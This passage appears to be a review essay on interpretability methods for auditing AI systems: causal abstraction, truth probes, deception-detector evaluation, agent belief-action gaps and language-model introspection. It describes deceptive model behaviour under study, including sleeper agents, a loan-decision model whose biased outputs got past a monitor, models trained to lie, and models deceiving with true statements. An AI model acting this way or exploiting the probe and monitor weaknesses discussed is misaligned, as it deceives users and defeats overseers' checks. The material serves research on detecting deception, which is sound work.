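The definition of causal abstraction does not require the mapping to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under five assumptions that if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The test then cannot show which of those algorithms a network uses.

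The two most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output. The others are that the inputs can be listed, that the network performs the task, and that its layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

The addition example shows why these assumptions are enough. Suppose the network never computes *x* + *y*. Since 5, 8 and 4 produce a unique pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can label that pattern "*s* = 13". After the swap, the mapping has to convert "*s* = 13, *z* = 3" back into activations, and it can produce a pattern that makes the network answer 16. The network then passes the test only because the mapping contains the algorithm.

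Sutter and colleagues found that they could train such mappings in practice, even for networks with random weights. The mappings scored over 80% on a task that requires checking whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, and 100% on the task of choosing between two names. Sutter and colleagues also matched an algorithm for the names task to Pythia-410M at every stage of its training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. They could also match the algorithm to the two smallest models tested, which never learned the task.

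Allowing only rotations makes failing the test possible again. With this restriction, Pythia-410M's score rose roughly in line with its performance on the names task and approached 100% only once the model was fully trained. But the restriction assumes that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, and researchers may not know whether it does. It also affects where they locate the variables. In the network that compared pairs, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but flexible mappings worked almost perfectly in all three. Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no formal argument for trusting the linear result, and that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

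Another safeguard is to test a mapping on unfamiliar material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. Researchers can use this check without knowing in advance how the network encodes information. The test material must differ enough from the training material, however, because the flexible mappings did work on new examples of the kind they were trained on.

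The theorem shows that passing an unrestricted test is no evidence of having found a network's correct set of parts, though the network may still have one. The result is a problem for pluralists too, because an explanation that fits every network equally well isn't useful for any purpose.

### What recurs

Realists can point to structure that recurs in different models. For example, circuits can keep the same procedure when the attention heads that carry it out change, a finding for which Hu and colleagues cite *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). The subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found also recur, even though the individual items don't. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue more broadly that different networks increasingly show the same behaviour and similar representations.

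This is a good reply to the view that the parts researchers find are arbitrary. But the cases show an algorithm or a subspace recurring, not a list of features, so they support realism about a network's coarse structure more than about its details. The theory that Simon and colleagues expect would likewise describe mostly coarse, aggregate properties of networks. Recurrence can also come from shared methods, just as latitude and longitude appear in every atlas because mapmakers share a convention. The test with random weights shows that stable items don't come from the method alone, but a different method might find a different set of equally stable items.

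Pluralism explains why different aims might require different parts, but not which of 45,543 interpretations to accept when the aim is the same. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a set of parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which could eliminate some of the interpretations. For example, the two that disagreed about a combination of gates that never normally occurs predict different outputs if a researcher forces the network into that state. If two sets of parts predicted the same result for every possible intervention, a pluralist would see nothing left to disagree about, while a realist would have to claim that one of them was correct for a reason that no experiment could reveal.

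Ghosh and colleagues have some evidence that different aims favour different dictionaries. They trained some dictionaries on random samples of activations and others on samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The dictionaries trained on random samples reconstructed activations better and did better on several intervention tests. Those trained on varied samples had items that were easier to describe automatically in 79% of comparisons. A pluralist would expect a trade-off like this. However, automatic descriptions also score well for networks with random weights, so the varied samples may have improved only a flawed measure.

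### Claiming that a deception feature is off

Suppose an auditor reports that a model's deception feature was off throughout a conversation. This is a claim about one item in one dictionary. A larger dictionary might split that item into several, such as one for hiding mistakes and another for insincere praise, and the auditor's item might not respond to both. The auditor's dictionary might also have no item for some kinds of deception, as the smallest GPT-2 dictionary had none for "make sure". Other items can also capture part of the concept, which researchers call feature absorption. If the item is unstable, an auditor who retrained the autoencoder might not find it again.

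Turning a feature off carries similar risks. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether suppressing features related to a topic would remove a model's knowledge of that topic. Of all their tests, the results of this one depended most on how they had set up the autoencoder.

A more reliable claim would be that removing a particular subspace stopped the model from deceiving people in a specified set of tests and did little other damage, and that the subspace recurred in dictionaries of different sizes and from different runs. Even this claim would cover only the kinds of input tested. A reply to the forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that an algorithm can match a network on every input in one set and stop matching when the set grows. A model that deceives people only in rare circumstances could therefore pass these tests.

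The case for realism would be much stronger if autoencoders with different training objectives, sizes and random starting weights all found the same directions, and if those directions predicted the effects of new interventions. Pluralism would gain support if one set of parts were best for detecting deception and another were best for removing it, provided that neither set was a subdivision of the other and no finer division did both jobs as well.

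## Whether truth probes detect what a model believes

An auditor who wants to catch a model lying needs evidence of what the model believes besides what it says. A common proposal is a truth probe, which learns to tell true statements from false ones. If a model asserts something that the probe scores as false, the model may not believe it. That inference is sound only if the probe detects belief. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, an internal representation would have to be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model to count as a belief. Experiments with truth probes bear on all four criteria, though most of the researchers who built the probes weren't testing a theory of belief.

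### Held-out topics and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) expected models to keep track of whether statements are true because this would help them predict the next words. For example, a model that has just written that the sun orbits the Earth may go on to call this an old misconception, whereas after a true statement it is more likely to move on to the other planets.

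Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly from tables. A true statement might give an element's atomic number, and a false one the number from another row. They trained a small non-linear probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, which tests both accuracy and uniformity across topics. At the best of the five layers they tried, the probe was right 71% of the time for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B. Guessing would score 50%. OPT scored only 54% when given a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a statement was true.

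The probes did worse on 245 statements that OPT had written, with an accuracy of at most 64%. They classified about 70% of these statements as true, although fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the probes were classifying any plausible sentence as true. A stricter threshold raised the best accuracy to 71%.

Collin Burns and colleagues started from coherence instead, which let them train a probe without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose two probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, minimise

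(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to every statement. Accuracy was often above 80%, but it was only 62% for GPT-J, the one model in the study built like today's chatbots.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried both methods on LLaMA 30B, using sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers.

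| Azaria and Mitchell's method | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences from a topic left out of training | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences, after training on other topics without negations | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences, after also training on the ordinary versions and on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that had learned nothing would score about 50%. Scores below 40% suggest that the probes often scored a negated sentence as if the "not" weren't there. Someone who believes that the Earth orbits the sun rejects the claim that it doesn't, so these probes failed the coherence criterion.

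Contrast-consistent search did no better, with accuracies between 50% and 57%. In one layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not", and it gave ordinary sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, whether or not they were true. These probabilities satisfy the formula almost perfectly, since they add up to 1 and neither is close to 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many other properties would also satisfy it. For instance, the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it isn't, also add up to 1.

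The formula also makes the probe's confidence meaningless as a measure of the model's confidence. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is.

An accurate probe might not detect the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the reversed predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on the original ones. A probe might similarly extract good information about truth that the model uses differently or doesn't use at all.

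### Two directions for truth

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new datasets of simple statements and also intervened on the activations, which provided evidence about whether the model uses the information that probes detect. According to Friedman and Duede's summary, sufficiently large models represent truth linearly, probes trained on one dataset also work on others, and interventions can make a model treat a false statement as true or a true one as false. This is much better evidence of belief than probe accuracy alone. But judging whether a sentence is true is only one task, and a belief should also affect what the model does when nobody has asked about truth.

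Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for the trouble with negation in *Truth is Universal*. They found two directions instead of one. A general direction separates true from false statements of both kinds, while a polarity-sensitive direction separates them one way for ordinary sentences and the opposite way for negated ones. With made-up numbers, the positions of four sentences might be:

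| Sentence | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth orbits the sun (true) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The sun orbits the Earth (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| The sun does not orbit the Earth (true) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| The Earth does not orbit the sun (false) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Training a probe only on ordinary sentences does not favor either direction. If the probe adds the two directions, it gets both ordinary sentences right and both negated ones wrong, which would explain scores below chance. A probe that uses only the general direction gets all four right. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

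This largely answers the objection that truth probes fail on negated statements. Friedman and Duede worry that a mind with a direction for truth that it rarely or never used would be very unlike ours. But having such a direction would not rule out belief if the model relied on the general one. Researchers would have to intervene on each direction separately to find out which one guides the model's output.

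### True, widely believed and likely to be said

Neither result rules out that the probes detect popular opinion or something else that usually accompanies truth, and wrong labels can make this problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the claim that humans have five senses, but Levinstein and Herrmann note that this is not clearly true, since many scientists count more. If the dataset labels a popular misconception as true, a probe that detects popular opinion will score better than one that detects truth.

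Some evidence suggests that the probes do more than measure how likely a sentence is. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability roughly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people often write the first sentence, if only to reject it. Azaria and Mitchell's probe correctly scored the true sentence higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.03. But they compared only 14 sentences this way, and a probe that doesn't measure how common a sentence is could still be detecting whether reliable writers would assert it.

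*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The model develops a direction that separates true statements from false ones because the distinction helps it predict what comes next. Trained language models show a similar pattern. A direction that arose this way might track the reliability of a text's author, in which case a probe that relied on it would give wrong results on any subject where generally reliable authors repeat a mistake.

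To separate these properties, a dataset needs statements on which they disagree.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Often written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Durant is a basketball player | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jennifer Aniston is a female person | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Earth is flat | No | No | Yes |
| Humans have exactly five senses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humans have more than five senses | Yes | No | No |

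With enough statements of each kind, researchers could see which column best predicts the probe's scores. In the last two rows, the model might believe the misconception, in which case a probe that detects belief should score it as true. Researchers could restrict these rows to cases where the model relies on the correct fact when solving some other problem.

### What a model believes while playing a part

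Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed experimentally that methods for finding a model's knowledge without labels can instead find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. They predicted that distinguishing the model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating would remain a problem. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would be useless for detecting lies, since it would classify everything the character sincerely said as true.

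Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They wrote 120 false statements that each character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Because both sets are false, any difference between them must come from the character's outlook or from something associated with it, such as how plausible the statements sound.

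They trained probes on ordinary facts and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. To test the model's behaviour, they made it assert one of the false claims, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for the false claims | Stood by them | Reasoned from them |
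|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions answered in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training from a written account of the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave much more widely. This model did not play a historical character, so Sturgeon and colleagues tested it on other falsehoods. The rise of 0.28 is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the behavioural rates cover 13 categories of statement. The comparison between rows is therefore rough. Even so, this model's probe scores moved furthest, although it gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions.

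In ordinary role-play, the probe results agree with the model's behaviour. A model playing Darwin gave up his mistakes when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended claims that were true both in Darwin's time and now far more often, 65% of the time. Simply instructing the model to play the character also left its representation of truth largely intact. So a good truth probe can still work while a model plays a character, at least when the character is as remote as Darwin.

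The results for character training are harder to interpret. The character-trained model defended its false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own, but its probe scores rose less than half as much. On an interpretationist view, its willingness to defend the claims and reason from them is good evidence that it has come to believe them. A representationalist might conclude that it has learned to argue for the claims without believing them. Probe scores can't settle this dispute, because it is about whether they or behaviour should count for more.

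The scores may also reflect the older confound. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the characters' false beliefs sound plausible and that the probes may be detecting coherence or likelihood. These beliefs averaged 0.43 after the first kind of training, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above ordinary falsehoods. Individual statements with higher scores tended to be defended more, but the correlation was only 0.21.

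A prompt that assigns a more believable role may change what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. They wanted Gemini to lie about its identity, but found it very hard to make it drop the claim without strong evidence that the claim was false. The effect disappeared when they told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen or gave it a more far-fetched identity. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed Gemini's belief, so that its answer was a mistake and not a lie. This is compatible with the results for Darwin, since a language model has much better reason to doubt that it is a Victorian naturalist than to doubt that it is another company's model. Smith and colleagues inferred the change in belief from Gemini's behaviour, and a truth probe on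 Gemini's statements about itself would be a useful check.

### Why deception detectors are hard to test

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples, because each label depends on a claim about what the model believes and wants. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

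Much deceptive behaviour in animals is not strategic. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests habit rather than a plan to mislead. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player acts on a view of what the opponent will think.

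The same doubt applies to sleeper agents, whose insecure code may only be a trained response to the year in the prompt. It also applies to a model whose loan decisions were checked by a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically, and its biased decisions got past the monitor. It may have been hiding the bias, or it may only have picked up a way of writing. To tell which, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its summaries change.

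Role-play makes the labels uncertain in another way. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House after a security breach. When the president asks whether everything is secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro says yes, which the benchmark counts as dishonest. But Gemini also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher. Gemini may therefore have been writing a character who lies, which isn't the same as lying to the reader.

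Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. Some look for statements that the model knows are false, instead of for deception. They do not have to show that the model intended to deceive, but they still have to show what it believes. Others use the model's written reasoning to label examples. An explicit plan to deceive is good evidence, but a detector tested only on such cases might be detecting the words, and a future model might not write its plans down.

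Researchers can also train models to lie. *Did You Lie?* describes 13 reasoning models trained in this way, whose written reasoning gives some evidence of what they believe. Detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. This suggests that tests with prompted lies make detectors look better than they are. However, part of the drop could have another cause, since training a model to say something false can also lead the model to believe it. The statement would then be mislabeled as a lie, and a detector would be right not to flag it.

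Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless. Like Dennett, they attribute to a system whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can infer from its actions where it thinks the food is. With a chatbot, the observer knows neither its goals nor its beliefs, and has little evidence except more text. The researchers therefore recommend studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

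### When an agent's actions don't fit its decoded beliefs

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as an agent moving around a small grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They recorded 3,194 decisions and trained probes to recover the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also estimated from its choices how much it valued each situation.

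The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by not choosing the best move according to its decoded beliefs:

gap = max<sub>*a*</sub> E[value of *a*] − E[value of the chosen move]

E is the average over the agent's possible positions, weighted by the probabilities the probe assigns to them. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to the agent being in one cell and 0.2 to its being in another. Moving right is worth 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, and the values for moving up are reversed. The expected value is then 0.8 for moving right and 0.2 for moving up, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.6.

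The average gap was 0.47 when the researchers forced the agent to choose before it had reasoned, and 0.27 after reasoning. The agent's choices thus fit its decoded beliefs better after reasoning, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. The probes placed the agent within one step of the right cell 96% of the time before reasoning and 61% after.

The size of the gap may be misleading. The estimated values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the values are wrong, a sensible move can look inconsistent. The later probes also used activations from the end of the reasoning, when the model may have been attending to its chosen move rather than its position.

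More direct evidence comes from asking the agent about its surroundings. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. However, the researchers asked these questions in separate runs, so the agent may not have registered the wall while it was deciding. They also tracked 682 changes in the agent's preferred move as it reasoned. Only 14 of these coincided with any of its answers about the current situation changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of the changes therefore didn't come from correcting a mistake about where things were.

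Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the agent's choice. Adding a sentence to its reasoning that endorsed its second-choice move usually made it switch, and did so in 63% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. Adding a direction associated with a particular move to its activations worked only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random direction. This shows that intervening on a decodable state can have little effect on behavior. But the direction represented a move, not the position of a wall or a key, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent uses the beliefs that the probes recovered.

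### Acting on a positive reading

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a heater is safe to leave on overnight, and a truth probe scores the sentence as false. If researchers have tested the probe on negations, unfamiliar topics and popular misconceptions, and have tested it on this model since its latest training, the shop has good reason to check the claim and review the chatbot's other answers. The score doesn't establish that the chatbot believes the heater is dangerous, because the sentence may only resemble things that careful writers avoid saying. The score is even weaker evidence that the chatbot meant to mislead anyone.

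A probe score that indicates no lie doesn't rule out deception either. The chatbot could mislead the customer by truthfully saying that nobody has complained about the heater, when the shop has never sold one. A probe that detects only falsehoods wouldn't flag that statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that aren't false.

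An experiment with an agent that both acts and speaks could establish more about belief. Suppose the agent sees a key in a red box and has to fetch it before a rival does. When the rival asks where the key is, the agent names the blue box, then opens the red one. The researchers place the key at random, so neither popular opinion nor common phrases indicate where it is. Using a probe trained on unrelated facts, they shift the agent's activations so that the probe classifies "the key is in the red box" as false instead of true.

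If the probe has found the agent's belief, the agent should now open the blue box and send the rival to the red one. Making the word "blue" more likely wouldn't produce this result, because the agent would still name the blue box to the rival. Damage to the network might cause mistakes, but would be unlikely to reverse both the action and the lie. The researchers could also increase the penalty for opening the wrong box, to check whether the agent believes the key is there or only accepts it for the sake of the task. If a probe trained on key locations passed these tests and the probe trained on general facts failed, the agent would have something like a belief about the key that the general truth probe doesn't measure.

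## Whether language models can introspect

Researchers would need fewer probes if they could ask a model what it believes or intends and trust the answer. But a model's report about itself is evidence about its internal states only if it depends on them. If developers have trained a chatbot to deny having hidden goals, it will give the same denial whatever its goals are. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people's reports about themselves can be unreliable too, because people often make up explanations of their own behaviour without realising it.

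Robert Long pointed out that a model's accurate reports about itself can come from general information about similar systems, so researchers began to test whether a model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't work out. More recent experiments test what a model detects about its own state.

### Privileged access and inference

Orthodox philosophical accounts hold that introspection gives people immediate and privileged access to their own mental states. Someone who realises they are angry only because they hear themselves shouting has inferred their anger from evidence that everyone else in the room also has. Other accounts hold that self-knowledge is largely inference of this kind.

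Comsa and Shanahan (2025) take the second approach in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Suppose a model rereads a story it has just written and, because the story is erratic, correctly reports that its temperature (the setting for how randomly it picks words) is high. This report counts as introspective because the high temperature made the story erratic, which led to the report.

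Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition leaves out what makes introspection useful, since anyone who read the story could reach the same conclusion. They require introspection to be more reliable than any process that an outsider without special knowledge could use with as little computation. Their definition is better for an auditor, who gains little by asking a model for a conclusion that its text already supports.

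Early studies of self-knowledge did not settle whether language models can introspect. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Lin and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, and found that this confidence roughly matched how often it was right. A model could do well on both tests without introspecting, by learning that questions about obscure people are hard, which an outsider could learn from the questions alone.

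A model may not need to introspect to predict labels based on its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, gave the model some labelled examples, and found that it could label new sentences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) matched the model's accuracy with simple classifiers given only the sentences' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them. The model could therefore have relied on the sentences instead of its activations.

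### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared a model with an outsider given the same information about it. They showed the model a prompt, such as an unfinished number sequence, and asked whether its answer would be even or odd. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers ran the prompt separately to get its actual answer. Before training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of prompts from 33% to 49%.

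The researchers then trained Llama 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour from the same number of examples. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's answers, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. In another experiment, further training changed a model's behaviour, and its predictions shifted to match without new examples of self-prediction. But models were poor at predicting properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

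Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that a model may predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. They asked models questions about language, without first giving them special training, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to text. A model's replies also predicted the probabilities of similar models, and they predicted its own no better than similarity alone would explain.

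The two results are compatible, because only Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves. But similarity could explain their result as well. They suggest that a model might answer the question about even numbers by internally working out its answer and then checking whether it is even. Its predictions would then follow any change in its behaviour. This is a kind of privileged access, because an outsider can't do it, but it doesn't require the model to represent anything about its own states.

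Plunkett and colleagues (2025) obtained what Singh and colleagues consider the most carefully controlled positive result. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with randomly chosen weights for five attributes. The weights never appeared in the training data. When the model was asked for them in a separate conversation, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. The correlation was 0.10 for ordinary GPT-4o, whose answers could reflect only what people usually care about. However, training may have taught the model facts about its preferences along with the preferences themselves. It could then recall those facts without observing how it makes a decision.

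### Injecting a thought

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used steering to change a model's internal state and asked the model whether it noticed the change. The researcher knows what changed, and the prompt gives the model no clue.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The state must influence the report internally, not through text that the model has already written and can read back. The model must also register something about the state before describing it. A model steered toward saying "love" could fail this last criterion. When asked what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about" and end with "love" without having registered anything. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it detected an injected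 thought, because a tendency to say "love" isn't enough to answer that question.

Lindsey tested whether Claude could detect concept vectors injected into its activations. The vector for "bread" was Claude's activations for "Tell me about bread" minus the average for other words. The prompt explained the experiment and said that half the trials would include an injection. A trial was a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before naming it, and then named it correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Claude answer "yes" to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. But when the prompt only asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

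In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the word's vector before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to accept it as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. This suggests that Claude checks its words against its earlier activations, which is a useful form of self-monitoring. However, the explanation it then gives can still be false.

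Other researchers have repeated the main experiment on open models, though small ones are harder to test. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that injections may push small models towards answering "yes" whatever the question.

### Noticing a change and knowing what it was

Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model both detects an injection and identifies the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32% at the best layers. Neither model identified the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and neither reported an injection in trials without one.

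They then looked for changes that affected one ability more than the other. The results below are for Qwen.

| Test | Noticing | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| Put the injected word in the model's earlier reply | Rises by up to 11 percentage points | Rises by up to 18 percentage points |
| Stop injecting before the model starts its answer | Hardly changes | Falls sharply for injections in later layers |
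| Record when each appears in the answer | Often clear from the first token | Wrong guesses after about 12 words, right ones after 15 to 43 |

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, a model names the right concept only because steering makes it likely to talk about that concept anyway.

They also point out that 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", and argue that wrong guesses would resemble the injected concept if the model had some access to it. But the automated grader counted related words as correct, which weakens this argument. A guess of "weather" for "lightning", for example, would not appear among the wrong guesses. The experiment that stopped the injection early is better evidence because it counted only exact mentions of the concept.

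*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, uses evidence from inside Gemma 3 27B to support the distinction between noticing an injected concept and naming it. The researchers found features in the later layers that promote the answer "no" and become less active after an injection. Restoring these features to their normal activity cut the rate of noticing from 40% to 10%. To test naming separately, the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept. Restoring the same features reduced correct answers only from 58% to 46%.

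Some evidence suggests that information about the injected concept remains available. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then asked it about the injection. They recovered up to 1.66 bits about which concept they had injected, roughly enough to narrow a list of equally likely concepts to a third of its length. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them. An observer's ability to recover the information doesn't show whether the model uses it. So far, there is much stronger evidence that models notice a change than that they know what changed.

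### Whether noticing is introspection

Even the evidence that models notice injected thoughts depends heavily on the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald asked a steered model whether someone had injected a thought into a different model. In many layers it said "yes" about as often as when they asked about itself, which suggests a bias toward "yes" rather than detection. In other layers it said "yes" more often about itself, which they first took as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself reduced its "yes" answers as much as asking about a different model did. At one setting, steering also led Qwen to report feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials, although it claimed to detect injections more often.

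Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection requires privileged access, but they argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states as states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Its reports might be reliable, but the program wouldn't be monitoring its states in the way that strong claims about introspection imply.

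Experiments tested whether models were detecting injections specifically or anything unusual. Some trials had no injection, but the prompt included a statement that the model was obsessed with a certain word. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 49% of these trials, compared with 11% of trials with a real injection. In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. It classified 40% of real injections correctly and 38% as prompt manipulation.

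This is good evidence that the models can't tell where a disturbance comes from. It is weaker evidence against introspection, because a person can notice feeling dizzy without knowing whether the cause is heat or a drug. Singh and colleagues make a similar point and say that even a model that passed their test might not be representing its own states. Better evidence of introspection would be an internal state that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, doesn't merely track something like the size of the activations, and makes the model more cautious in its answers.

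Macar and colleagues rule out the simplest alternative, that some injections happen to point in a single "yes" direction. If so, an injection and its exact opposite could not both trigger detection. For pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often, steering from one towards the other and the reverse both triggered detection 23% of the time. The mechanism is therefore more complicated than a push towards "yes", but it could still be a general detector of unusual activity.

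Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, avoided yes-or-no answers by injecting a disturbance into the model's processing of one of nine sentences and asking the model which one it was. When they injected at the first layer, OLMo 3 32B chose correctly 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, even though it had not yet been trained as a chatbot. When they injected six layers later, its accuracy fell to 38%.

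A linear probe found the disturbed sentence 99% of the time. A probe on a version of the network with random weights was still right 37% of the time. The disturbance therefore leaves a trace that attention carries forward even in an untrained network, and a model could report it without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The result also shows that Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition is ambiguous, because the model has an advantage over someone who sees only the text, but not over someone who can train a simple probe on its activations, as an auditor often can.

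### When a model answers "no"

A model's denial may reflect its training more than its internal state. Before chatbot training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues found in OLMo that false alarms nearly disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. But such training can also teach a model to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from the chatbot version of Gemma, it detected 64% of injections, up from 11%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%.

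Lederman and Mahowald found a similar effect in trials where Qwen and Llama denied noticing anything. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Later layers reduced this ratio, so an auditor who recorded only the final answer would miss the effect.

For safety, tendencies that a model acquires in training matter more than disturbances added by a researcher. Betley and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing self-reports of such tendencies by training models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, but they had no evident reason to hide the tendency. Lindsey warns that a model with better access to its own states might also become better at concealing them, so experiments like this one also need versions in which an honest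 report would put the model at a disadvantage.
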